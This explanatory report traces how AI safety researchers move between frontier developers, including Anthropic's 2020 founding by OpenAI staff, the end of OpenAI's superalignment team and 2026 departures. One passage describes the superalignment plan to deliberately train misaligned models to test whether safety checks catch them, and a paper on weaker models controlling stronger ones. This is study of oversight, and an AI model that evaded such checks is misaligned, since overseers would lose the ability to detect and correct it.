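# How AI safety researchers move between frontier developers, and what slows them

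## Who moves, between which companies, and in what steps

Andrea Vallone, a senior safety researcher, moved in January 2026 from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, to its rival Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*, she had spent three years at OpenAI, where she founded the Model Policy research team and later led work on how a chatbot should respond to users who show emotional dependence or mental distress. At Anthropic she joined the team working on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Her new manager, Jan Leike, had left OpenAI in May 2024. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Having a Mental Health Crisis*, citing WIRED, had reported that Vallone would leave OpenAI at the end of 2025, and Field (2026), in *An OpenAI safety research lead departed for Anthropic*, reported that she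 had joined Anthropic by 15 January. If she left as planned, the gap between the two jobs was about two weeks.

The few companies that train the most capable AI models employ researchers who study the dangers of those models. Since 2020, these researchers have moved between the companies individually and in groups.

AI companies overtake one another, so safety researchers' ability to move between them matters beyond their own careers. Anyone who expects experienced safety staff to be at work wherever the most powerful AI appears is assuming that they can follow when a different developer takes the lead. Whether they can, and what they would give up to do so, depends largely on practical matters such as share grants, notice periods and background checks.

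### Which companies count

A frontier developer is a company that trains some of the most capable AI models of its time. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are the usual examples.

The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* reproduces a more exact test from California law. Under that law, a frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. A "large" frontier developer, together with its affiliates, also had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. The department must review these definitions every year from January 2027, which is sensible because a fixed amount of computing will not mark the frontier for long.

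The legal test suits a regulator, who needs to know in advance which companies have duties, but it suits the question about safety staff less well. Model capability is what matters to someone deciding where to work, and computing power is only a rough guide to it. A company could pass the threshold and still be far behind its rivals, and a company with unusually efficient methods might come close to the top with less computing power.

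### Who counts as a safety researcher

A safety researcher works mainly on preventing severe harm from AI systems. This work includes alignment, testing models for dangerous capabilities (such as helping someone build a biological weapon), and developing safeguards that block misuse.

Some people count only "AGI safety" research. OpenAI uses AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work. In *Exodus at OpenAI*, Goldman (2024) describes AGI safety as the search for techniques to keep such a system from causing a catastrophe. This research is hard to separate from other safety work in practice. Goldman notes that some of the most effective ways of controlling existing models came from people who were mainly concerned about future ones. Vallone also moved between the two areas, from work on the distress of present-day users to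 a team that studies model risks in general.

The nearest legal definition of a safety researcher is the "covered employee" in California Legislature's *Labor Code section 1107*, an employee responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These incidents include loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, and theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) that leads to harm. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill behind this law, covered employees gain whistleblower protection when they report a catastrophic danger, but late amendments excluded contractors. Because the definition depends on duties rather than job title, it would probably include a security engineer who guards the weights but might not include a theorist working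 on problems of the distant future.

Job duties are a better guide than motives to who counts as a safety researcher. The Brussels Times' *They're 'playing with our lives'* (2026) recounts that Jacob Coxon left OpenAI for Anthropic in search of a more cautious approach. In September 2026 he quit the industry, accusing both companies of recklessness. He moved for safety reasons, but his job at both companies was pre-training, the stage at which a model absorbs vast amounts of data, so he was not a safety researcher. A count of movers depends on whether it includes people like him. Joe Carlsmith is harder to classify. His *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) explains that he was leaving a charitable funder to help design Claude's character and the written specification of how it should behave. Whether that counts as safety research depends on how much of the job is about preventing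 severe harm.

The size of the group is therefore uncertain. Olson (2026) gave a rough estimate in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a summary of her column, puts it at about 373 full-time staff among more than 11,000 at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. The summary also notes that the count doesn't define "safety role", so it may include alignment research, policy work and content moderation. The numbers vary widely by company, from roughly 200 people at OpenAI to a reported two or three at xAI.

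A columnist's count is weak evidence. The true number could easily be half or double that, but it is almost certainly in the hundreds. In a group that small, a dozen people changing employers is noticeable, and a company with three safety staff loses a third of them when one resigns.

### Where they go

Vallone moved to a direct rival. So did Arthur Conmy, a senior research engineer who left Google in 2026 to work on safety at Anthropic, according to Outlook Business' *Google Set to Lose Two More Researchers to Anthropic*. Such moves can let a researcher work on another company's strongest models from the inside. A former employer has more reason to resist these moves than any others, because what the researcher knows could help a competitor.

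Safety researchers also move to non-profits. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), Joe Benton announced that he would soon join METR, an independent organization that evaluates the safety of AI companies' systems. Researchers can also join a government body that tests models or writes rules for them. Neither kind of employer sells a competing model, so these moves pose less of a commercial threat to the old company. The drawback is that an outside evaluator can examine an unreleased model only if the developer allows it or a law requires it.

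The founder of a new company can set its priorities from the first day, but may wait years for a frontier model to apply them to, and the people who come along may not stay. Kahn and Goldman (2026), in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup*, reported that three members of the founding team at Thinking Machines Lab were returning to OpenAI. Their story is about AI talent in general and isn't evidence about safety staff in particular, but it suggests that people move between large developers and new companies in both directions.

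Only a move to a frontier developer, or to a new company that becomes one, can put a safety researcher inside the leading company. In explaining why he went elsewhere, Benton argues that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety, because falling behind would do them too much harm. Someone who believes that may not want to join the leading company, however easy the move. Any plan that relies on safety staff moving to whichever company leads therefore needs them to be willing as well as able.

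### The lead, and why speed matters

The developer with the most capable models at a given time has the lead. Outsiders can judge who leads only from released models and published results, and a company may have stronger models it hasn't released. A researcher at one developer may therefore learn late that another has moved ahead.

When a different company takes the lead, safety researchers may not need to move there. The new leader can learn safety methods from published papers and may already have capable safety staff. But some of the work can only be done inside the company, such as testing a model before its release, watching how a training run develops, and arguing with the people who set the launch date. How much a change of lead matters for safety staff depends on how much of the work must be done inside and how well the new leader already covers it.

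It also depends on how long the lead lasts and what happens during it. A fast takeoff is a rise from roughly human-level AI to far superhuman AI within months or less. LessWrong's *AI Takeoff* similarly distinguishes a "hard" takeoff, which lasts minutes, days or months, from a "soft" one, which lasts years or decades. The usual explanation for why progress might become so quick is a feedback loop in which AI systems take over AI research and produce better AI systems, which do the next round of research faster. Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* uses "software intelligence explosion" for a period of rapid progress that comes from AI improving AI software.

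Forecasters can choose different starting points for measuring an AI takeoff, so two of them could agree about every event and still disagree about whether the takeoff was fast. In work on takeoff speeds for Open Philanthropy, the funder that Carlsmith later left, Tom Davidson measured the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could readily automate all of them. People still do most of the work at that starting point, so a takeoff measured this way allows more warning than one measured from human-level AI.

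Researchers disagree about whether AGI is near. Goldman reported in 2024 that Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun all thought it was still decades away. By September 2026, people at rival companies had worked together on the possibility of an intelligence explosion. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) lists Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic among its co-authors. Their collaboration shows that people at both companies take the possibility seriously enough to study it, but not that they expect it to happen.

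Takeoff speed matters a lot for moves because researchers need time to become useful at a new company. Suppose that takes six months from the decision to move. A researcher would miss a tenth of the new leader's time in front if it kept its position for five years, but would miss all of a six-month takeoff that started on the day of the decision.

### The steps of a move

A move between frontier developers has eight steps, in roughly this order:

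1. **Deciding.** The researcher concludes that the work would go better, or matter more, at another company.
2. **Receiving an offer.** The other company proposes a role, a salary and usually a grant of its own shares.
3. **Giving up equity.** The researcher loses shares that have not yet vested, meaning those that the grant's schedule has not yet made the employee's own.
4. **Signing exit papers.** The old employer may ask for promises about what the researcher will say afterwards, including a non-disparagement clause, a promise not to criticise the company.
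5. **Serving notice.** The contract may require a notice period, or contain a non-compete clause that keeps the researcher from working for a competitor for a set time.
6. **Leaving secrets behind.** The researcher hands back files and devices, and must keep the old employer's trade secrets out of the new job.
7. **Passing vetting.** The new employer checks the researcher's background, ties and conduct before or while opening its sensitive systems.
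8. **Gaining access and trust.** The researcher obtains permission to work with the strongest models, and colleagues start to rely on the newcomer's judgement.

The steps don't always happen in the same order. An offer often comes before any decision to leave, and an employer can vet a recruit who is still serving notice elsewhere. Because steps overlap, adding up their lengths overstates the total delay. A single choice can also belong to two steps. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, decided about his shares and his exit papers together. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reported that he said he gave up equity to stay free to criticise the company.

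Some people complete most of these steps in days. Mint's *Who is Cat Wu?* reports that Catherine Wu, a product leader at Anthropic, confirmed a job at OpenAI the week after she left and denied that a chance to sell her shares sooner had influenced her. Non-compete terms in Britain will probably keep John Jumper, a Nobel laureate leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic, from starting until the year after his departure became public, Outlook Business reports. Neither is a safety researcher, but a safety researcher with Jumper's contract in Britain would face the same wait.

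Researchers can also lose access and trust after years in a job. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what it called a breach of trust over sensitive information, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The researchers dispute this account, and one of them, Mikita Balesni, believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. A rival considering hiring any of them would have to decide which account to believe while seeing little of the evidence.

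Three groups need to understand these steps. Researchers weighing a move need to know what they will lose and what they should refuse to sign. A company hiring from a rival carries the legal risk if the recruit brings secrets, and it decides how soon the recruit sees anything important. Planners, such as a funder or a government office counting on safety staff to move to whichever company takes the lead, need to know the whole sequence because one slow step can delay the entire move.

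### What friction does

Friction is anything that delays a researcher's move between employers, costs them money, or limits their work and influence afterwards. These effects differ enough to need separate treatment.

Delay is the time between deciding to leave and starting useful work. It depends more on takeoff speed than the other effects do, as the six-month move example shows. Lost money is mostly forfeited equity. The amount doesn't depend on how fast AI progresses, although a researcher who expects a fast takeoff may care less about losing it. A new employer can often replace the money with a larger grant, but a binding non-compete clause still applies unless the old employer agrees to waive it.

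A researcher can sometimes choose between waiting a few months for shares to vest and leaving at once without them.

Researchers who change companies may also lose influence, which is harder for outsiders to see than a delayed start or lost pay. A recruit might start on time with full pay, yet avoid the most relevant projects because they are too close to the old employer's secrets, or spend the first months without access to the strongest model. Someone who led a team at one company may have less say at the next. Start dates often become public and share grants sometimes do, but almost nobody outside a company can tell whether its managers listen to a new colleague. Evidence about friction is therefore likely to be strongest on delay and money and weakest on influence, which may matter most for safety.

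## How OpenAI staff left together and founded Anthropic

In December 2020 Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, told a company meeting that he was leaving, and six colleagues went with him. They launched Anthropic, a rival developer, about four weeks later, according to Mint's *Anthropic IPO*. Their exit is the obvious precedent for anyone who hopes that safety staff could leave a developer together and continue their work elsewhere, though leaving meant the group spent years away from the most capable models.

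### From resignation to company

The people who left had produced much of OpenAI's best-known research. Amodei had played a leading role in developing GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models that preceded ChatGPT. His sister Daniela was vice president of safety and policy, and Jack Clark ran the policy team. Financial Express' *How seven OpenAI defectors built Anthropic into a trillion-dollar AI contender* names the other four as Jared Kaplan, Chris Olah, Sam McCandlish and Tom Brown.

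When Anthropic (2021) introduced its team the following May, it listed the team's earlier work on GPT-3, scaling laws (how models improve with more size, data and computing power), interpretability (finding out what happens inside a model) and learning from human preferences. Some of this work is safety research, and some of it made models more powerful. The group was safety-minded, but probably not everyone in it was a safety researcher.

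According to 量子位's *好多瓜！Altman与Dario闹掰内幕给我看爽了* (2026), a Chinese summary of an article by Kevin Roose in *The Atlantic*, the seven planned their exit in a secret Slack group, where they worked out whom to bring, where to raise money and how many chips they would need. Daniela Amodei led the exit negotiations with their lawyers, according to a Wall Street Journal report republished by To Vima. The talks, code-named "The Divorce", covered how many OpenAI employees could go, how long each company would refrain from hiring the other's staff, whether the leavers could take internal research with them, and whether either side could disparage the other in public.

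龙 reports in *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事*, another Chinese account of Roose's article, that Clark had just typed a message of love to his colleagues during the December meeting when OpenAI removed all seven from the call, cancelled their email and Slack accounts and locked their laptops remotely. In a warmer public announcement on 29 December, OpenAI (2020) said that Amodei and "a handful" of colleagues were planning a project that would probably involve less product development and more research. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said he looked forward to working with them for years to come.

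More people left early in 2021. LinkedIn profiles suggest that Nicholas Joseph went in January and Amanda Askell in February. The founders formally set up Anthropic in January, and on 28 May they announced a first funding round of $124 million. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led the round, and the other investors included Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google.

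Published counts of the group run from seven to about thirteen, mostly because some include only founders and others include everyone who left OpenAI to join them. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document an American company files before it sells shares to the public, describes the founders as the two Amodeis and "five other co-founders". Wikipedia's *Anthropic* adds an eighth, Ben Mann, and Fletcher and Khan's *Pathways to AGI* (2026) also calls him a co-founder. The figure of eleven dates back at least to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021), which counted the siblings and at least nine other OpenAI employees who had joined them by June. To Vima puts the number who joined the siblings at "nearly a dozen", for a total of about thirteen. Seven is therefore the best count of founders, and eleven to thirteen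 is the best estimate of how many people OpenAI lost to Anthropic in the new company's first months.

### The reasons each side gave

Amodei has described the split as a difference of vision. NDTV's *Anthropic Co-Founder Dario Amodei Explains Why He Left Sam Altman's OpenAI* reports two reasons he gave on a podcast in February 2026. He and his colleagues believed that larger models would be dramatically more capable, which OpenAI's leaders were only starting to accept. He also thought that models as capable as the human brain would transform economies and politics, and he doubted that OpenAI was serious about building them responsibly. He was blunter that June, telling Bloomberg that he saw no point in arguing with people whose vision he didn't share and whom he didn't trust, according to Mint's *'Why argue with someone you don't trust?'*.

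The distrust had a long history. In 2017 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, proposed raising money by auctioning rights to future AGI to governments, 龙 reports. Amodei wrote to them that December that the plan would intensify an arms race. An OpenAI spokesperson told *The Atlantic* that the company had briefly considered becoming an international project but had never considered selling AGI to any country. Later, while OpenAI negotiated a $1 billion investment from Microsoft, Amodei fought to protect a promise in OpenAI's charter to stop competing with a safer AGI project and help it instead. Altman told him that Microsoft would not agree. Amodei also came to believe that Altman had given him an incomplete list of the customers approved to test GPT-3.

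Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025) traces the break to a fundamental disagreement over how seriously to take the risk that AI could devastate civilization. To Vima's account gives more weight to disputes over power and credit. Dario Amodei felt that Altman underplayed his contributions, and he was angry to learn late about a planned meeting with Barack Obama. Altman once accused Dario and his sister Daniela of plotting against him, which they denied. Altman later had his executives review one another, which started another fight.

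OpenAI described the departures differently in its 2020 announcement. It said the departing staff shared its goals but preferred research to products, and that safety remained a company-wide priority and a key part of Mira Murati's new role as a senior vice president. Altman has since given a more personal explanation for the departures of safety researchers in general. The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation* reports that he told The New Yorker his "vibes" didn't fit much of traditional AI safety.

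Altman's honesty became an issue in court in May 2026, in a lawsuit by Elon Musk, an early funder who wanted OpenAI to return to non-profit status. Musk's lawyer confronted Altman with testimony from former colleagues, according to DW. Altman rejected the portrayal and called himself honest and trustworthy, Fortune (2026) reports. According to The American Bazaar (2026), another witness, Joshua Achiam, said that Musk had once called him a jackass for saying that a rush towards AGI was reckless, and that Amodei and a colleague then gave Achiam a joke trophy urging him never to stop "being a jackass for safety".

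Most of these accounts date from 2026, when both companies were preparing to go public and had reason to describe the split in flattering terms. The 2017 email and the trophy are better evidence because they predate the rivalry. They suggest that Amodei's concern about safety was real, but not that it was enough to make him leave. When Altman came to his house late in 2020 to ask him to stay, Amodei demanded to report directly to the board and said he couldn't work with Brockman. Reporting to the board would have given him more power over safety decisions, but neither condition was a safety policy. He probably would have stayed longer, despite his worries about safety, if he had had colleagues he could work with.

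### What the group kept

The group that left OpenAI in 2020 stayed together as a team, whereas a researcher who moves alone joins an existing team with its own priorities. Kaplan and Olah had once shared a house with the Amodeis, and several of the founders had worked together on the same models. They also trusted one another enough to plan a rival company in secret, even though any of them could have exposed the plan.

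Members of the team also continued their earlier research at Anthropic, whose first agenda included making models easier to interpret and building human feedback into model development. A researcher who moves alone might find that the new employer has no interest in their research program or has already given it to someone else.

The biggest difference is that founders control their company's purpose. In his final weeks at OpenAI, Amodei wrote a memo that distinguished "market" companies, which do good by selling products, from "public-good" companies, which do safety research and address the dangers of AGI. He thought the ideal was 75% public good and 25% market. At OpenAI he could only recommend that mix, but Anthropic's founders could write their purpose into the company's structure.

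Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. A separate Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, can elect a majority of the board. According to the S-1, the seven founders jointly hold a special share that gives them 50.1% of the vote on most stockholder matters. Someone who joins Anthropic from a rival now gets no comparable say. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely and that, with the employees, they can overrule the trust.

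A group can also bargain when it leaves. OpenAI had much more reason to negotiate with seven senior people who could take others with them than it would have had with one researcher, who might just be given exit papers to sign.

### What it cost

The founders gave up OpenAI's models and computing power and had to raise the money to replace them. Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street* gives the later dates, which readers can use to work out how long Anthropic took to reach the frontier.

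| Event | Date | Months after founding |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic founded | January 2021 | 0 |
| $124 million funding round | May 2021 | 4 |
| $580 million funding round | April 2022 | 15 |
| First release of Claude | March 2023 | 26 |
| Release of Claude 3 | March 2024 | 38 |

Which release counts as Anthropic's first competitive model is debatable. The first Claude competed for customers after 26 months, but OpenAI released GPT-4, a stronger model, in the same month. The largest Claude 3 model, released after 38 months, beat GPT-4 in Anthropic's own benchmark results, so 38 months is the better estimate of the time Anthropic took to reach the frontier. A company can finish a model well before releasing it, so the real figures may be somewhat lower.

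Anthropic had announced $704 million in funding before it released Claude. Before releasing Claude 3, it announced another $450 million round and a commitment of up to $4 billion from Amazon. Depending on investors was risky. Anthropic had announced that Sam Bankman-Fried, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led its 2022 funding round, and FTX collapsed that November.

An individual who joins an established developer avoids almost all of this. Vallone, for example, joined a company that already had frontier models. Anthropic's founders had to wait about three years to work on a model of their own that matched the best. They didn't waste those years, since some safety research works well on smaller models, but they had no inside role in testing or delaying the strongest models of the time. A fast takeoff that started on the day they resigned would have ended before they had a product.

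### Could a group do it again?

Several conditions that helped the founders no longer hold. Most obviously, entering the field now costs far more. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic has raised $141 billion, more than a thousand times its first round, and has committed roughly $800 billion to computing power. Investors now put far more money into new AI companies than they did in 2021, but the founding team of Thinking Machines Lab didn't stay together even though the company was valued at $12 billion.

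Frontier teams were also small. Anthropic had about 40 people at its 2022 funding round, and it now has thousands. In 2020, a dozen people could hold much of the knowledge needed to build a leading model, but a dozen safety researchers who left together today would probably lack many of the skills they would need.

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 and ended the day worth about $1.27 trillion, according to 钛媒体's *硅谷最昂贵的一场分手*. Employees with unvested shares in a company that valuable have a much stronger financial reason to stay than OpenAI's staff had in 2020.

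Developers have also become more secretive. OpenAI had published detailed papers on GPT-3 and scaling laws, so Anthropic's founders could rebuild a good deal from public knowledge. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size and training method. A group that leaves a developer now knows more that its old employer would regard as a trade secret.

A group could still move together to an existing rival. Its members would keep their working relationships and get access to a frontier model much sooner than at a new company, but they would have to accept the rival's governance. For safety staff who want to follow the lead, this looks more realistic than founding another Anthropic.

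### A safer competitor or another racer

Amodei justifies founding Anthropic by arguing that a responsible company at the frontier changes how the others behave. According to Financial Express, he told TIME he hoped Anthropic's existence would cause other organizations "to become more like us". In the Bloomberg interview, he argued that trustworthy companies should work together and leave untrustworthy ones little choice but to adopt the same standards. Supporters can point to Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to restrict access to its Mythos Preview model because of the model's cyber capabilities, and to its refusal to let the Pentagon use Claude for domestic mass surveillance or lethal autonomous weapons.

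Critics see Anthropic as one more company in a race. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) suggests that the generative AI boom might not have come so quickly without the companies' rivalry. On this view, good intentions matter less than the pressure each company puts on the other to move faster. Anthropic's plans partly support this view. Mowshowitz reads its S-1 as a plan to have AI systems improve their successors, and a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails. The Pentagon dispute also shows the limits of leading by example, since Altman responded by announcing a deal for OpenAI to do classified work for the Defense Department.

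Anthropic may have both raised safety standards and shortened the time available to meet them, and nobody can observe how fast OpenAI would have moved without it. The critics' case is weaker if Google or another company would have pressed OpenAI just as hard. Amodei's case depends on rivals adopting costly precautions they would otherwise have skipped, and the Pentagon episode suggests they may not.

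OpenAI also lost experienced people in the split, while it was still the leading developer of language models. It soon recruited Jan Leike to lead its alignment team, which made up for part of the loss until he too left for Anthropic in 2024.

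## Where members of OpenAI's superalignment team went, and moves since

In July 2023 OpenAI gave Jan Leike a larger alignment team, which he would lead with Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founder. The team was to work on superalignment, the problem of getting AI systems much smarter than people to do what people intend. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), existing alignment methods depend on people supervising a model, and people won't be able to reliably supervise one much smarter than themselves. OpenAI hoped to solve the core technical problems within four years.

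The team planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, then run it on vast amounts of computing power. To check that it was safe, the researchers would automate the search for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside the model. They would also deliberately train some misaligned models to see whether their tests caught them. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023) reported a tweet from Leike that said most of the earlier alignment team had joined the new one. OpenAI therefore had much of its long-term safety research in a single group.

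The plan needed a lot of computing power, and OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over the four years. The promise was looser than it sounded. It covered only what OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so if the company's total compute grew fivefold, the pledge would be 4% of that total. OpenAI also pledged the compute to superintelligence alignment in general, which it expected many teams to work on, and not to this team alone. The timing was vague too. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites a person familiar with the team's work who said the team never learned whether to expect 20% every year, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year with most of the total at the end.

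Half a dozen people told Kahn that the team never received anything close to 20%. The team drew on OpenAI's ordinary quarterly budget, and executives routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. It published some research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

Most of these people said the shortage of computing power got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman and then had to take him back. Sutskever, the only team member with enough influence to argue successfully for more, had voted to fire Altman and never returned to work. One source said the team had been short of computing power from the start.

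### How the team ended

Sutskever announced his departure in mid-May 2024. Leike posted "I resigned" on 15 May, according to Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI*. Two days later he explained why, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power. OpenAI told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other jobs in the company.

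OpenAI described disbanding the team as an improvement. It said it would integrate the team's work more deeply with its research teams, and that the change had begun "weeks ago", according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). If so, OpenAI was already breaking up the team when Leike resigned, and he may have left partly because of that. Altman and Brockman thanked him and said the company would emphasize testing the models it was developing more than theories about how to make future ones safe.

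Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, blamed the safety staff. According to The Decoder, he argued that people who gather around a shared fear of disaster develop increasingly extreme beliefs until the organization marginalizes them and they leave. A related theory is that OpenAI's managers no longer expected AGI soon and cut the team's resources accordingly. This is less likely because OpenAI gave Leike's role to John Schulman, a co-founder who thought AGI might come soon.

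### Where the leavers went

The best-known people who left OpenAI's superalignment team and related jobs in 2024 spread out among a rival, new companies and non-profits.

| Person | Work at OpenAI | Left | Destination | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Governance research | April 2024 | AI Futures Project, a non-profit he founded | Lost trust in the leaders' ability to handle AGI responsibly |
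| Ilya Sutskever | Co-leader of superalignment | May 2024 | Safe Superintelligence, a company he co-founded | Wanted to pursue a project that mattered to him personally |
| Jan Leike | Co-leader of superalignment | May 2024 | Anthropic | Products had taken priority over safety |
| John Schulman | Leike's successor | August 2024 | Anthropic, then Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025 | Wanted to focus on alignment and hands-on research |
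| Miles Brundage | Leader of AGI Readiness | October 2024 | A non-profit he co-founded | Wanted more independence and freedom to publish |
| Steven Adler | Research on dangerous capabilities | Late 2024 | The same non-profit as Brundage | Later said the pace of AI development terrified him |
| Lilian Weng | Head of safety systems | Late 2024 | Thinking Machines Lab, as a co-founder | Wanted to try something new |

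On 28 May, thirteen days after he resigned, Leike announced that he was joining Anthropic to continue the same research. He was still there in January 2026, when Andrea Vallone joined his team. He is the clearest example of a safety researcher taking a line of work from one frontier developer to another, though he had to leave behind most of the people doing it.

Schulman followed Leike to Anthropic in August, so OpenAI lost two heads of alignment to the same rival in three months. In his farewell post, Schulman said that OpenAI's leaders had supported alignment research and that his reasons for leaving were personal. He stayed at Anthropic for about six months before becoming chief scientist of Thinking Machines Lab. His second move suggests that a company can't count on keeping researchers, even those who joined for the work it does best.

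Sutskever's public farewell was friendly, but PYMNTS's *OpenAI Dissolves 'Superalignment Team,' Distributes AI Safety Efforts Across Organization* reports that he had disagreed with Altman about the pace of AI development. His new company said its first product would be safe superintelligence. He became its chief executive in July 2025, when another co-founder, Daniel Gross, left.

Kokotajlo, Brundage and Adler gave up inside access in return for independence. 莊's Chinese report on OpenAI's departures, *OpenAI再失一名元老！*, describes Brundage and Adler's non-profit as pressing AI companies to maintain high safety standards. In August 2024, within months of Kokotajlo's departure, he and another former employee, William Saunders, wrote a letter that a current employee could hardly have signed. They told a California senator that OpenAI's objections to an AI safety bill did not seem to be in good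 faith, Goldman reports.

### How many people OpenAI lost

Kokotajlo gave the most widely quoted estimate, telling Goldman in August 2024 that OpenAI had employed about 30 people on AGI safety and that about 16 remained. By that count, roughly 14 people, or 47%, had left.

This count comes from one former employee, who had become a critic of the company. He left in April, so he didn't see the later departures from inside, although he still had friends there. Goldman's article includes no list of the 30 and no rule for deciding who belonged among them. OpenAI's spokesperson defended the company's safety record but didn't offer a different number.

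The number of departures is plausible. Goldman names eight people who left after or around the same time as Sutskever and Leike. With those two and Kokotajlo, that makes eleven. The starting figure of 30 is harder to trust. The superalignment team still had about 25 members after its leaders resigned, and OpenAI had other people working on AGI safety, including Brundage's team. If the starting number was actually 40, the same 14 departures would be 35%. Some of those who stayed had also moved to teams where they could work on similar projects, and another observer might have counted them differently.

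The estimate also measures OpenAI's loss, which is larger than the loss to AI safety as a whole because Leike and Schulman both continued alignment research at Anthropic. Unlike Anthropic's founders, the people who left in 2024 didn't plan their departures together. Kokotajlo thought they were "sort of individually giving up". They had no shared destination, and each faced the exit terms alone.

### Vallone and Scandinaro cross in opposite directions

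Leike's presence at Anthropic probably made it easier for others to follow. Vallone seems to have worked at OpenAI during his last year or so there. According to The Decoder, she contributed to GPT-4, GPT-5 and OpenAI's reasoning models, so she joined Anthropic with long experience of how a rival's models behave. Reports of her move describe it as a new job and don't mention any protest.

A month later Dylan Scandinaro moved in the opposite direction, leaving a safety role at Anthropic to become OpenAI's head of preparedness. He took charge of the team that assessed whether OpenAI's models could cause catastrophic harm. The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety* reports that Altman called him "by far the best candidate" and planned to work with him on changes across the company. Scandinaro wrote that AI could bring great benefits but also "extreme and even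 irrecoverable harm", and that there was not much time to do the work.

Scandinaro left Anthropic, which has the stronger reputation for safety, for a senior job at OpenAI, which many safety researchers had left. Most of the others went from OpenAI to Anthropic. A researcher who wants to reduce the danger from the strongest models might reasonably prefer a company where safety needs more work, provided the job comes with enough authority.

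He held that job for about five months. In July 2026 OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, put the company's safety teams under Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice president of research and safety. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* reports Chen's argument that this would involve safety staff earlier and more directly in decisions about models and launches. Critics replied that a safety team inside the research organization has less power to delay a product.

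The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July. OpenAI denied this on 18 August. A spokesperson told The Next Web that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026). The Financial Times didn't withdraw its report.

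Both sides accept that OpenAI had given responsibility for biological risk and cybersecurity to senior staff in existing teams, but they disagree about whether a Preparedness team still existed after that. Nobody seems to have lost a job, and Scandinaro stayed to work on the implications of self-improving AI. That may be the most important part of his old subject, but he was no longer looking at catastrophic risk as a whole, which OpenAI had hired him to do.

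There are good arguments for spreading the work out. A central team can write warnings that nobody acts on, while specialists inside the teams that build the models may catch problems sooner. OpenAI could still act on a warning after the reorganization, since it slowed development of its next model that August because of the model's cyber capabilities. Still, a recruit who accepts a senior safety job at a rival is relying on a team structure that the rival can change.

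OpenAI created a Mission Alignment team under Joshua Achiam in September 2024 and broke up its AGI Readiness team the next month, when Brundage left. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that the company disbanded Mission Alignment in early 2026 and moved its seven members elsewhere. OpenAI called the change a "routine reorganisation", according to Panda (2026), *OpenAI restructures mission alignment team, appoints Joshua Achiam as 'Chief Futurist'*. The team's job was to promote OpenAI's mission of making AGI benefit everyone, which is much broader than research on controlling superhuman systems, though some accounts treat it as the successor to superalignment.

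### Exits that were not moves to a rival

Achiam became OpenAI's chief futurist when his team ended, and in July 2026 he announced that he would leave on the 24th, after nine years at the company. 莊 reports that he gave no particular reason beyond having thought about it for a long time, and added that people could also work towards safe AGI outside the leading companies. 吕 (2026), in *OpenAI首席未来学家宣布离职*, argues that the futurist job had taken him away from product safety and left him no say in launches beforehand. That would help to explain his timing, but Achiam didn't blame the job. He named no new employer.

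Johannes Heidecke left in the same month, as OpenAI merged safety and research under Glaese. He had joined OpenAI in 2021 as a safety analyst and succeeded Weng as head of safety systems in 2024. No destination was reported for him either. Neither he nor Achiam can be counted as a gain for a rival or a loss to AI safety until he has a new job.

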